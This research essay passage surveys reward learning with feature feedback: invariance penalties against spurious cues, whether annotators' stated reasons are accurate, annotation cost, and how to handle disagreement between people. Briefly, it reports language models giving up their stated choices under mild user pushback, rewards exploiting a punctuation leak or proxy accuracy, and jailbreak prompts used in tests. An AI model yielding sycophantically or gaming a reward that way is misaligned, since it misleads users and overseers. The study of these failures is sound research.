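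Katakkar and colleagues attribute the difference to what annotators marked. Annotators marked 21% of the vocabulary in the reviews as evidence at least once, compared with 80% in the inference task. A word like "amazing" suggests praise almost anywhere, but few words suggest a contradiction by themselves. A reward that depends on relations between objects may be more like the inference task in this respect.

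Annotators may not need to mark every review. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 78.1% to 85.3% when a quarter of the training reviews were marked, and to 83.5% when all of them were. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that the partial set happened to balance the two training goals better, so the higher score isn't evidence that marking fewer reviews is better.

### The invariance penalty under common rules

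To test automatic methods, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. This test suite has seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. They compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including invariant risk minimization, by training on all but one environment and testing on the one left out. They gave every method the same network architectures and 20 random choices of settings, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

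They also varied how to choose among the 20 settings. A developer normally checks the settings on spare data from the training environments. A second option is to leave out each training environment in turn and check the settings on it. The third, which they call an oracle, uses data from the test environment, which a developer would not have in practice.

| Data used to choose settings | Coloured digits, ordinary / IRM | Average of seven datasets, ordinary / IRM |
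|---|---|---|
| Spare training data | 52.0% / 51.8% | 67.0% / 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% / 36.3% | 63.8% / 62.9% |
| Test environment | 58.5% / 70.2% | 68.9% / 69.2% |

IRM clearly wins on the coloured digits only when the oracle is used to choose its settings. Colour still predicts the label in held-out training data, so choosing settings on that data favours a penalty too weak to stop the model relying on colour. IRM's small lead in the bottom right cell comes entirely from the coloured digits. Without them, IRM averages 69.0% and ordinary training averages 70.7%.

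These results are six years old, and most concern a slightly different problem. In the other six datasets, the environments differ in things such as drawing style or camera location, and none has a planted cue that reverses. The results therefore show that the penalty rarely helps with arbitrary variety, but not that it fails against a false cue whose strength visibly changes. Their more lasting contribution is the rule that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. Ovinnikov and colleagues' invariance penalty for rewards still has no such procedure.

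### Planted cues in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tests the more favourable case, in which the cue's strength does change between environments. It compares IRM with ordinary training on three tasks, which are to predict whether a book review is helpful, what topic a news article covers and whether a film description belongs to a thriller or a romance. The cue is correlated with the label in training but indicates the wrong label at test time. The correlation is created in one of three ways. In the first, the label determines a word, such as "sun" or "moon", that a program inserts throughout the text. In the second, a hidden factor influences both the label and the inserted word. In the third, the correlation comes from how examples are selected, for instance by keeping mostly long romances and short thrillers. In the first and third cases, the cue agrees with the label 70% of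 the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.

| Source of the cue | Book reviews, ordinary / IRM | News, ordinary / IRM | Films, ordinary / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Hidden factor | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM beats ordinary training in all nine comparisons, but scores 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data. This is much stronger support than DomainBed gave it, but several design choices helped. The researchers set the default penalty strength to the value that most often did best or nearly best on the *shifted* data, a selection method Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call an oracle. They also flipped a fifth of the training labels in the first case, so that the real signal wouldn't dominate. In an appendix, IRM's lead on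 book reviews with an inserted word falls from 61 points when a quarter of the labels are wrong to 26 when none are. On news without label noise, ordinary training does better, at 80.7% to IRM's 73.3%.

In the hidden-factor rows of the same appendix table, ordinary training beats IRM on all three tasks, at every noise level and every penalty strength. This is hard to reconcile with the second row above, or with the paper's statement that IRM was consistently better. The evidence for the other two sources of correlation is therefore firmer.

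In a more natural test, a model had to choose which of two professions, such as physician or nurse, a short biography described. In training, 99% of the people in one environment and 80% in the other had the gender more common in their profession, and in testing none did. IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. The learner never received the gender labels, but the researchers used them to build the two environments, so they had already identified the cue. The paper also cites Dranker and colleagues (2021), who found little benefit when they treated natural genres of text as environments and more when they built the environments around a known bias.

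A cue with its own meaning was harder to remove. A program inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. When this pairing was later reversed, ordinary training scored 57.4% and IRM 67.1%, but on unmodified reviews IRM was less accurate (71.6% against 75.9%). With IRM's penalty set this strong, the wrong name made the model more accurate on positive reviews, so it had reversed part of the association instead of ignoring it. Averaging the effects on positive and negative reviews hides some of this reversal.

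All of these models were linear classifiers on top of a language model that the researchers left unchanged. The paper warns that IRM may behave differently when training adjusts the whole network, as reward-model training often does.

### Why the headline gains cannot be compared

The reward-learning experiments differ even more than the classification experiments do.

| Study | Extra information | Supplied by | Features or environments | Change tested |
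|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobu and colleagues, FERL | Feature traces | An expert; 12 novices | One missing feature, or one to three taught from scratch | New start and goal positions |
| Basu and colleagues | The feature behind each choice | Simulated users; ten students | Seven features | New traffic scenes |
| Hwang and colleagues, ReCouPLe | A reason for each choice | Fixed sentences or a program | Size and colour, over two or four tasks | Swapped colours; a new task |
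| Chen and colleagues, IMPEC | Ranks for selected attempts | Simulated annotators | One known cue in each of six tasks | Cue evened out in three tasks; states the policy seeks out in three |
| Merker and colleagues, ASQ | Demonstrations focused on one feature | Simulated teachers; 12 people | Four features | Attention to a neglected feature, with no cue reversed |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues | The source of each demonstration | The data's grouping | Three or five groups in grid worlds | Altered bodies and friction, for simulated robots |
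| Hwang and colleagues, Masked IRL | Which inputs are irrelevant | GPT-4o | 19 inputs, five features | New preferences; disturbed inputs |
| Peng and colleagues, ALGAE | Missing features, as code | GPT-4o | One feature added at a time | A moved goal |
| Moya and colleagues | Tied answers | Edits by the researchers | Three misleading hotel features | Pattern removed or reversed |

Only some of these tests break a correlation, and the size of a gain depends heavily on how far the correlation breaks. In the warehouse example, one learner follows colour whenever the cues disagree, while the other uses only size.

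| How often people pick the red box in the test | Colour learner | Size learner | Gain from using size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% | −15 points |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | 65 points |

Both learners are the same in every row, yet reversing the cue can produce a gain 13 times as large as weakening it, and a study that kept the cue intact would make the remedy appear harmful. Studies also measure different things, such as reward accuracy, policy success or regret, so their scores can't be compared point for point. The quality of the feedback differs too, since a perfectly accurate reason from a program gives the learner more information than a hurried reason from a person.

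### A fair test

A fair test would have every method learn the same task from the same pool of annotators. The task could be fetching toy boxes of varying size, sturdiness and colour in a simulator. Annotators would want large, sturdy boxes, and colour would be the misleading cue. The designers should also add a second misleading cue, such as the box's position on the shelf, without telling the people who write the feature questions or set up the environments. Otherwise the test would measure only how well each method removes a cue that someone has already found.

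The budget should be measured in minutes of human time. A review rewrite took five minutes, so ten hours allows 120 edits, or 1,800 plain comparisons if each takes 20 seconds. One group should spend the whole budget on plain comparisons, as Huang and colleagues' control suggests. The invariance group would also get plain comparisons, but the time spent arranging different environments and recording which is which should count toward its budget. Time spent checking a language model's guesses should count too.

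An experiment should vary the correlation in training as well as in testing. In one version, the preferred box would be red 90% of the time in both training environments, so an invariance penalty would have no difference to detect. In others, it would be red 90% of the time in one environment and 80% or 50% in the other. Each learned reward would then be tested on scenes where the preferred box is red 90%, 50% or 10% of the time. If people's answers are good, feature feedback should work about equally well in every version, while the penalty should work better the more the correlation differs between training environments.

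Every group should have the same number of attempts to choose its settings and no access to the scenes with the changed correlation. Researchers could report oracle results separately. They should also repeat the whole experiment, including the choice of settings, because one lucky choice can make a method look better than it is.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons can't be the final measure, since Tien and colleagues found rewards that scored above 90% and still produced useless behaviour. Standard benchmarks for distribution shift don't test for this problem either. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of naturally occurring shifts, explicitly leaves out cases in which the data depend on the model, and training a policy to seek high reward creates such a case. Comparing the approaches therefore requires training a policy on each reward, with the same amount of optimisation, and scoring what the policy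 does.

Scoring the trained policies is harder with real annotators, because there is no formula for what they want. Researchers could give half the annotators a known goal to teach, which allows exact scoring but doesn't show whether people can teach their own preferences. The other half would teach their own preferences, then watch pairs of trained policies without knowing which method produced which, and choose the one they prefer.

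## Whether people can report what they care about, and at what cost

Someone who says "I picked it because it is large" gives a robot information that the choice alone doesn't, provided that size really was the reason. Much of the research on feature feedback hasn't had to test whether people's stated reasons are their real ones, because a program supplied the reasons or the researchers told participants what to care about. Psychologists have been testing this since the 1970s. The early results were discouraging, but some recent results are much better.

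### Reasons that could not be right

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

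People also reported influences that didn't exist. In another experiment, students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the story. But 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the emotional impact.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who are asked for a reason judge which causes would be plausible, as an outsider would, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had participants read a job application and rate the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants then said how much each detail had affected their ratings, and outsiders who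 hadn't seen the application guessed how large those effects were.

| Quality rated | Correlation between participants' reports and the real effects | Correlation between participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Each correlation rests on only five details, so all but the highest could easily be due to chance. A later reanalysis of the data found evidence that participants did have some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Their conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests, because they expect accurate reports when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, as the size of a toy box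 would be. People are much less likely to report that a box's place on the shelf influenced them.

A false explanation of a choice can still help a reward learner. The passers-by presumably wanted good stockings, not right-hand ones, so "the knit is finer" describes what they value better than their choices do. Whether the explanation helps depends on the method. Peng and colleagues' learner would give position no weight, because nobody mentioned it. ReCouPLe requires the stated reason to explain the choice by itself. Since the stockings differ only in position, its network could do this only by treating position as knit, and it would learn to reward the right-hand pair.

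### When someone swaps the choice

The stockings experiment shows an error in the group's answers but not which individuals were wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect errors by individuals. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it.

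Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including swaps they only later claimed to have noticed, they caught at most 26%. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. Others described their original choice, for example by mentioning a smile when the face in front of them was solemn. Raters found explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of ordinary ones, so a developer couldn't filter out bad reasons by looking for hesitation. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) calls this effect *choice blindness* and presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research.

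In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with the kind of data that developers use to train language models. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the choices, the next page presented the rejected response as the one the worker had selected and asked for a reason. Language models then classified the explanations, with some manual checking.

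| What the explanation contained | Share of the 200 swapped trials |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the response they chose | 9.0% |
| Details of the response they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Details of the response they had rejected | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either | 35.5% |

Although 91% of swaps went undetected, the middle rows matter more for feature feedback. Of the 111 explanations specific enough to trace, 62% described the real choice, even though the page showed the other response. The last row reflects a more ordinary problem, which is that a comment such as "Good response. I like it" gives a learner no information about features, even when it is honest.

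Wu treats the result as a threat to the preference labels. This goes further than the experiment, because an ordinary annotation platform records the choice before asking for a reason and doesn't swap it. An unnoticed swap shows that someone can justify either response, which doesn't make their first choice arbitrary. The result gives more reason to doubt explanations collected afterwards, when the annotator can see only one of the two options.

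People may also notice more than they say. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured the pupils of people who had chosen between photographs or faces. Their pupils widened when their choice had been swapped, whether or not they objected, and they often failed to report swaps they had noticed. Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps covertly. I would put it less strongly, because a wider pupil is a sign of surprise or arousal and doesn't prove that the person knew what had happened.

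An explanation that someone invents out of politeness misleads a reward learner as much as one they believe, but it is easier to prevent. An annotation page could include a button labelled "this isn't what I chose". Warnings may help less, since *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found that they led eyewitnesses to notice sooner, but not more often, that their choice had been swapped.

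Language models are not an obvious replacement. Wu told 15 of them, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred a response they had rejected. When their earlier explanation was still in the conversation, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. When only a bare label remained, DeepSeek-R1, one of those nine, accepted it 51.7% of the time, though six of the 15 models stayed near zero. Mild disagreement from the user had a much larger effect. Among the 13 models Wu properly tested for this, the median model gave up its choice 91.4% of the time.

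### People who knew their own weights

The best evidence for asking people what they care about comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, which differed on nine listed attributes, and then rated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted weights to the choices, much as a reward learner would, and compared them with the participants' ratings.

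| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

When Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Morris and colleagues also paid observers to study another person's choices and guess the weights. The observers' correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who made the choices. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about their reasons than an outsider does.

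The conditions were also much more favorable. Every attribute was named and visible, and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected fairly accurate reports here. A robot's designers can copy these conditions by listing the features, warning annotators that they will have to explain their choices, and asking for the explanations right away.

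Accuracy still varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted it, including people's own ratings of their insight. A developer therefore can't find good annotators by asking people how self-aware they are. The result was less favourable in Farber (2026), a student thesis in which 471 people chose between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9% named the same top attribute that their choices implied. But each person made just 27 choices, so the fitted weights must have been quite uncertain.

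Morris and colleagues could check people's reports against their choices because the attributes varied enough to estimate the weights from those choices. A robot needs reports most when two cues always vary together, but in that case the choices can't show whether the reports are accurate. The developer can still test each annotator's reports on other features. If every large box so far has been red and every small one blue, the developer can also ask for the annotator's reason first and then show a large blue box next to a small red one.

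Repeating the question cannot replace such a check. Suppose size and colour were equally likely beforehand, and an annotator who names size is right 75% of the time. One answer of "size" makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of size. If errors were independent, ten such answers would make the odds 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to 1. But if all ten answers come from one belief about why people choose boxes, the odds are still 3 to 1. Nisbett and Wilson found that people's errors were systematic in this way, whereas Basu and colleagues' model treats each answer as independent evidence.

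### Naming, confirming and showing

Merker and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguishes three ways a robot can ask about features. It can ask a person to judge an example (a *label query*), to perform the task (a *demonstration query*), or to answer a question about a feature directly (a *feature query*). A feature query can be open ("What mattered?") or closed ("Did colour matter?"), and people answer the two differently.

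One of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments used both open and direct questions. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name, among other things, a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When asked openly why they had given each answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. When asked directly about the pairs, about a third said that they had probably had an effect. But for some words nobody reported an effect, and for others up to 2.4 times as many students reported one as could plausibly have been influenced.

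Prompting thus brings out true reports that people would not volunteer, along with false ones. Prompting also helped in robot teaching. In the tests of counterfactual demonstrations, people struggled to list the relevant concepts unaided but usually recognised one once the robot pointed it out. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed and the researchers had assigned the goals.

As with a language model's masks, wrongly ruling out a feature that matters does more harm than keeping one that doesn't. People tend to report plausible causes and deny implausible ones, so the danger is that they will rule out a feature that matters to them for a reason they find hard to believe or embarrassing to admit.

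Showing a feature takes more work but doesn't require the person to put it into words. Nisbett and Wilson accept the philosopher Michael Polanyi's point that people can perform skilled actions they can't describe. Someone may be able to guide a robot arm to a comfortable distance without being able to say what that distance is. But a demonstration can omit a feature when the scene offers no chance to show it. Merker and colleagues give the example of an obstacle at the edge of the workspace, which the arm wouldn't have come near anyway.

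### What "close" means

Even a truthful answer has to be translated into something the robot can compute. Suppose a person says "don't go close to the laptop", and the robot correctly concludes that distance to the laptop matters. It has to choose between two ten-step paths. Path A stays 35 cm from the laptop throughout. Path B comes within 10 cm for one step and stays 60 cm away for the other nine.

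| What the robot computes | Path A | Path B | Path it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 35 cm | 55 cm | B |
| Steps within 30 cm | 0 | 1 | A |
| Steps within 40 cm | 10 | 1 | B |

If the person meant "never within 30 cm", a robot that averages the distance picks the wrong path, however large its weight on distance. Telling the robot again that distance matters won't help, because it already has the right feature but is using the wrong function of it. Tien and colleagues' experiment had a failure of this kind when the spoon moved behind the patient's head. A robot's requests to people can be ambiguous too. Merker and colleagues' teachers interpreted a request about the laptop in two different ways.

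Morris and colleagues' results suggest that people find it harder to report how they combine attributes. Only 40% of their participants combined the attributes as a weighted sum, the form that a linear reward assumes. The others used shortcuts, such as considering just one attribute. Between 35% and 47% of participants described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% for random guessing. So even if a person reports accurate weights, a linear reward may combine them in the wrong way.

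People can more easily translate a word like "close" into a distance by showing the robot what they mean. A feature trace in FERL ends where the distance feels comfortable, so several traces that end about 30 cm from the laptop show where "close" stops. The traces give less information about how quickly the discomfort grows inside that boundary. Answers to yes-or-no questions about particular scenes, as in Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping, can also locate the boundary without anyone defining the word.

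### What the answers cost

Most studies of feature feedback report how many answers people gave, but not how long the answers took. In the table, each comparison, rating, named feature or written reason counts as one answer.

| Study | Human input | Amount per feature | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | 20 comparisons, each with a named feature | About 6 answers | Ten students |
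| Peng and colleagues | 30 comparisons, each with six feature ratings and a description | 40 answers | 12 people |
| Morris and colleagues | 100 choices, then nine ratings | About 12 answers, one of them a rating | Over 200 people in each study |
| Bobu and colleagues, FERL | Feature traces | 10 traces | 12 people |
| Merker and colleagues, ASQ | Extra demonstrations about one or two neglected features | Up to 5 demonstrations in all | Simulated teachers |
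| Hwang and colleagues, ReCouPLe | At least 200 comparisons per task, each with a reason | 400 answers about one relevant feature | Fixed sentences |

The researchers chose how much to collect, so these amounts are not minimum requirements. Peng and colleagues' full method took 240 answers from each participant instead of 30, but they found no significant rise in effort. Merker and colleagues warn that a long list of candidate features burdens people and makes their feedback worse.

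Ratings take the least work of any input in the table. In Morris and colleagues' home studies, nine ratings contained about 80% of the information about the weights that the researchers had fitted to 100 choices. In the film study, the figure was 72%. However, participants gave the ratings after making the choices and might have done worse without the practice. Rewriting text takes far more work. At five minutes each, the 1,700 rewritten film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues used for training represent roughly 140 hours.

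Using simulated people makes several of these methods look less demanding than they would be with real people. ReCouPLe's reasons took no human effort to write and were never vague. Chen and colleagues' annotators were programs. The experts in Ovinnikov and colleagues' invariance experiments were also programs, so adding another environment took no human time.

With real people, the time needed for another environment depends on how much the false cue varies. Suppose each comparison in the two-warehouse example takes 20 seconds. A standard sample-size formula gives the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

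| How often people pick the red box in each warehouse | Comparisons needed per warehouse | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 50% | About 17 | 11 minutes |
| 90% / 80% | About 200 | 2.2 hours |
| 86% / 84% | About 5,000 | 56 hours |

Asking "Does colour matter?" takes perhaps 20 seconds, and five comparisons between a large blue box and a small red one take under two minutes. If someone already suspects a cue, asking about it is much quicker unless the environments differ sharply. But each question covers one feature, while the same 400 comparisons can test every feature the robot records, including ones nobody thought to ask about. The comparisons also teach the robot what people prefer, so the extra work is mostly in arranging the second warehouse. That takes almost no work if the company already has one and kept its records separate.

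## Whether disagreement between people is noise or preference

Comparing two warehouses can expose a false cue only if people in both want the same thing. If they want different things, an invariance method discards the differences that a personalised method is meant to learn. The same choice between discarding differences and learning them arises on a smaller scale when several people teach one robot and the algorithm treats each person as an environment.

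### Three people and a laptop

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each teach a robot to carry coffee, and all three want the cup upright. Ana worries about spills and wants the cup far from the laptop. Ben wants the same, but less strongly. Carla works at the laptop and wants her coffee within reach. An upright cup scores 1 and a tilted one 0, and a path far from the laptop scores 1 and a near one 0. Ana's weights for (upright, distance) are (2, 2), Ben's are (2, 1) and Carla's are (2, −2). All three answer the same number of comparisons, each of which changes only one feature.

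All three pick the upright cup 88% of the time. They pick the far path 88%, 73% and 12% of the time, which averages 58%. Pooling their answers therefore gives a weight of 2 on uprightness and 0.31 on distance. The distance weight matches none of their individual preferences, and it depends on how many of the comparisons each person supplies. If Carla supplied half of them, it would be −0.15.

The best weight on distance differs from person to person, so the invariance criterion drops distance and keeps (2, 0). A personalised method fits separate weights over the same two features. The table shows how often each robot's choice between a far and a near path, with the cup upright on both, would match the person's own:

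| Reward | Weights | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | (2, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled | (2, 0.31) | 88% | 73% | 12% | 58% |
| Personal | Each person's own | 88% | 73% | 88% | 83% |

Personal weights do much better here, but only because the example is built so that the three people want different things. They also don't determine what the robot should do when Ana and Carla share a desk.

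### Why the differences may mean nothing

Ovinnikov and colleagues, who treat experts' preferences as interventions, assume that all the experts at least partly pursue the same reward. If so, something other than taste must explain why Carla's paths stay close to the laptop. Perhaps her desk is too small for a wide detour and she has got used to the short route, or she finds it hard to steer the arm around the laptop. A personal reward would make the robot repeat her habit or clumsiness at a large desk, where it could do better.

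Small samples can also make people with the same preferences look different. If all three people are indifferent to distance and each answers five comparisons by tossing a coin, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them picks the same kind of path four or five times. A reward fitted only to that person's answers would give distance a weight of at least 1.39, positive or negative. A shared reward avoids this error and also works for a fourth person who has answered no comparisons.

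Results on real data give this side some support. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into a population part and a personal deviation:

w_person = w_population + δ_person

They fitted this model to two collections of people's choices between language-model answers, PRISM and Community Alignment, which both record who made each choice. On Community Alignment, with 200 people and a median of 225 comparisons each, setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy on held-out comparisons by less than 0.1 percentage points. For people who were not in the training data, learning a deviation from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and learning it from more comparisons never raised accuracy above that of the population part alone.

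The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. In synthetic data with planted preferences, a person's own reward predicted their choices about 40 points better than another person's did, whereas the difference was about zero in both real collections. Eldagla and colleagues warn that the method could have missed preferences that were weaker or that the model represents badly. Their population part also comes from pooling, so the result supports a shared reward but does not show that this reward should leave out the features people disagree about.

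They also give a reason to distrust some earlier gains from personalisation. The released code for LoRe, a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues, formatted each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward could pick the preferred answer from the punctuation alone. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%.

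### When an average serves nobody

A shared reward does the most harm when the same concept has opposite weights for different people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of *hidden context*, their term for anything that influences people's answers but is not an input to the reward. In the coffee example, the hidden context is who is answering. In other cases, it can be the instructions an annotator received or a momentary slip.

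They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to unlimited pooled comparisons, with every pair of options equally likely to appear, ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The count reflects how often people prefer an option but not how much it matters to them.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 units per user, but pooled comparisons favour leaving it out by four to one. An invariant reward would be no better for the poorer students. The information lowers utility for one group and raises it for the other, so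 the criterion would make the chatbot indifferent to it.

Pooling is less harmful when the hidden context acts like ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the context shifts each option's utility independently and with the same distribution. But no method that receives only pooled comparisons can recover the average-utility ranking in every case. Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, since exaggerating can move the result toward the one they want.

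Their remedy is to learn a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single score. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that people prefer A to B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model also yields r², the share of the variation in utility that the observed features explain. A low r² suggests that hidden context matters.

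Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured how often an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Comparisons used in training | Ordinary reward prefers the harmful answer | r² in the mean-and-deviation version |
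|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 0.77 |
| Both, unlabelled | 25.1% | 0.53 |

The drop in r² shows that the method detected the mixture without labels for the two aims. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of utility values. When answers were scored by the average of this distribution, it ranked the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, which is worse than the ordinary reward. Scoring answers by the bottom 1% of the distribution reduced this to 13.4%, because an answer that is helpful but harmful scores very low under one of the two aims. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with both scoring methods, two points below the ordinary reward.

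However, a wide distribution doesn't show why people disagree. Random mistakes can widen it as much as lasting differences between people can, and the model never learns which users want to hear about the grant.

### Shared features with individual weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose learning exactly that. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a system that always gives the first disappoints 49% of people every time. One that mixes the answers in those proportions disappoints everyone about half the time. Their reward for person h is

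r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h

where x is the prompt and y the answer. A neural network learns the features φ from everybody's comparisons, which have to carry an anonymous label for the person who made each one. To adapt the reward to a newcomer, the system freezes φ and fits only the weights w_h, an ordinary logistic regression.

Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the error on training data can differ from the error across the whole population. With m people and n answers from each, its main term grows with the square root of

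(V_within / n + V_between) / m

Here V_within is how much the loss varies among one person's answers, and V_between is how much the average loss varies from person to person. More answers from the same people reduce only the contribution of V_within, so learning about disagreement takes more people. The theory also supports treating disagreement as noise when everyone has the same preferences, because a model that can tell people apart then gains nothing and may need more data.

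The main experiments used simulated people who liked (+1) or disliked (−1) each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. When each property is as likely to attract as to repel, an invariant reward would discard all 13. The model did not see these properties and had to learn its own features. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated people, it correctly predicted about 70% of their choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons did no better than leaving that model unchanged, which suggests that the features have to be learned from data that distinguish between people. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the ten comparisons in their prompts, did about as well as guessing.

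These simulated people never made mistakes, so every disagreement between them reflected a preference. In a more realistic test, eight or ten existing reward models took the place of individual people, and the method matched or beat its baselines in most cases. But Barreto and colleagues first kept only the examples on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority.

Several methods keep the shared features and try to make better use of a few answers. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a common starting point for everyone's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a probability distribution representing a person from a few of their answers, then derives their weights from it. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which concerns image generation, adds a penalised personal deviation to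 a population weight, much as Eldagla and colleagues do.

The penalty is a compromise between the two sides, because it treats a person's difference from the pool as noise until they have given enough answers to support it. Suppose a newcomer picks the far path four times out of five. Those choices alone imply a weight of 1.39 on distance, while the pooled weight is 0.31. Adding half the squared deviation from the pooled weight to the loss gives an estimate of 0.83. With 40 far choices out of 50, the estimate rises to 1.27.

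### People who see alike but want opposite things

Sharing features across people assumes that those who disagree still perceive a task in similar terms. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied how much this shared view helps a learner. In their simulation, each of 100 actions had a random morality score m between −3 and 3. In each round, an agent chose one of ten of these actions and received that action's score plus noise as its reward. The agent also had a table giving the similarity of actions i and j as 6 − |mᵢ − mⱼ|.

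Wynn and colleagues then substituted random scores for up to 80 of those used to compute the table. Over 4,500 runs for each of two learning algorithms, agents with more accurate tables took fewer immoral actions while learning (rank correlations of −0.60 and −0.69). They also reached the best actions sooner. Even tables that correlated at only about 0.35 with the true one gave better results than a standard method without a table.

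The simplification is severe, because the table came from the same scores the agent was trying to learn. It revealed nearly everything about those scores except which end of the scale was good. Wynn and colleagues propose that human-like representations are necessary for learning human values, but their experiment shows only that such representations make learning faster and safer. In a later version, they collected judgements of value and similarity from people, extended the work to ten aspects of human values, and presented it as a route to personalisation.

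Under their formula, reversing the sign of every score leaves every similarity unchanged, so two people with exactly opposite values would produce the same table. Ana and Carla, whose weights on distance are 2 and −2, see the same amount of difference between the near and far paths. The similarity questions that Bobu and colleagues use to learn representations could therefore produce the same features for both women, and only their choices would show that they want opposite things.

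### Asking the same person twice

Anonymous choices can't show whether people differ. Suppose a large office has equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Carla, and together they pick the far path 58% of the time. An office where everyone has the same slight preference and picks it 58% of the time would produce identical data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that repeated answers can tell these cases apart:

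(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement between one person's two answers) = τ / 2

Here τ measures lasting disagreement. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, τ is the variance, across people, of each person's average choice.

| Office | Two people disagree | One person's two answers disagree | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like Ana, Ben and Carla | 49% | 27% | 0.43 |
| Everyone picks far 58% of the time | 49% | 49% | 0 |

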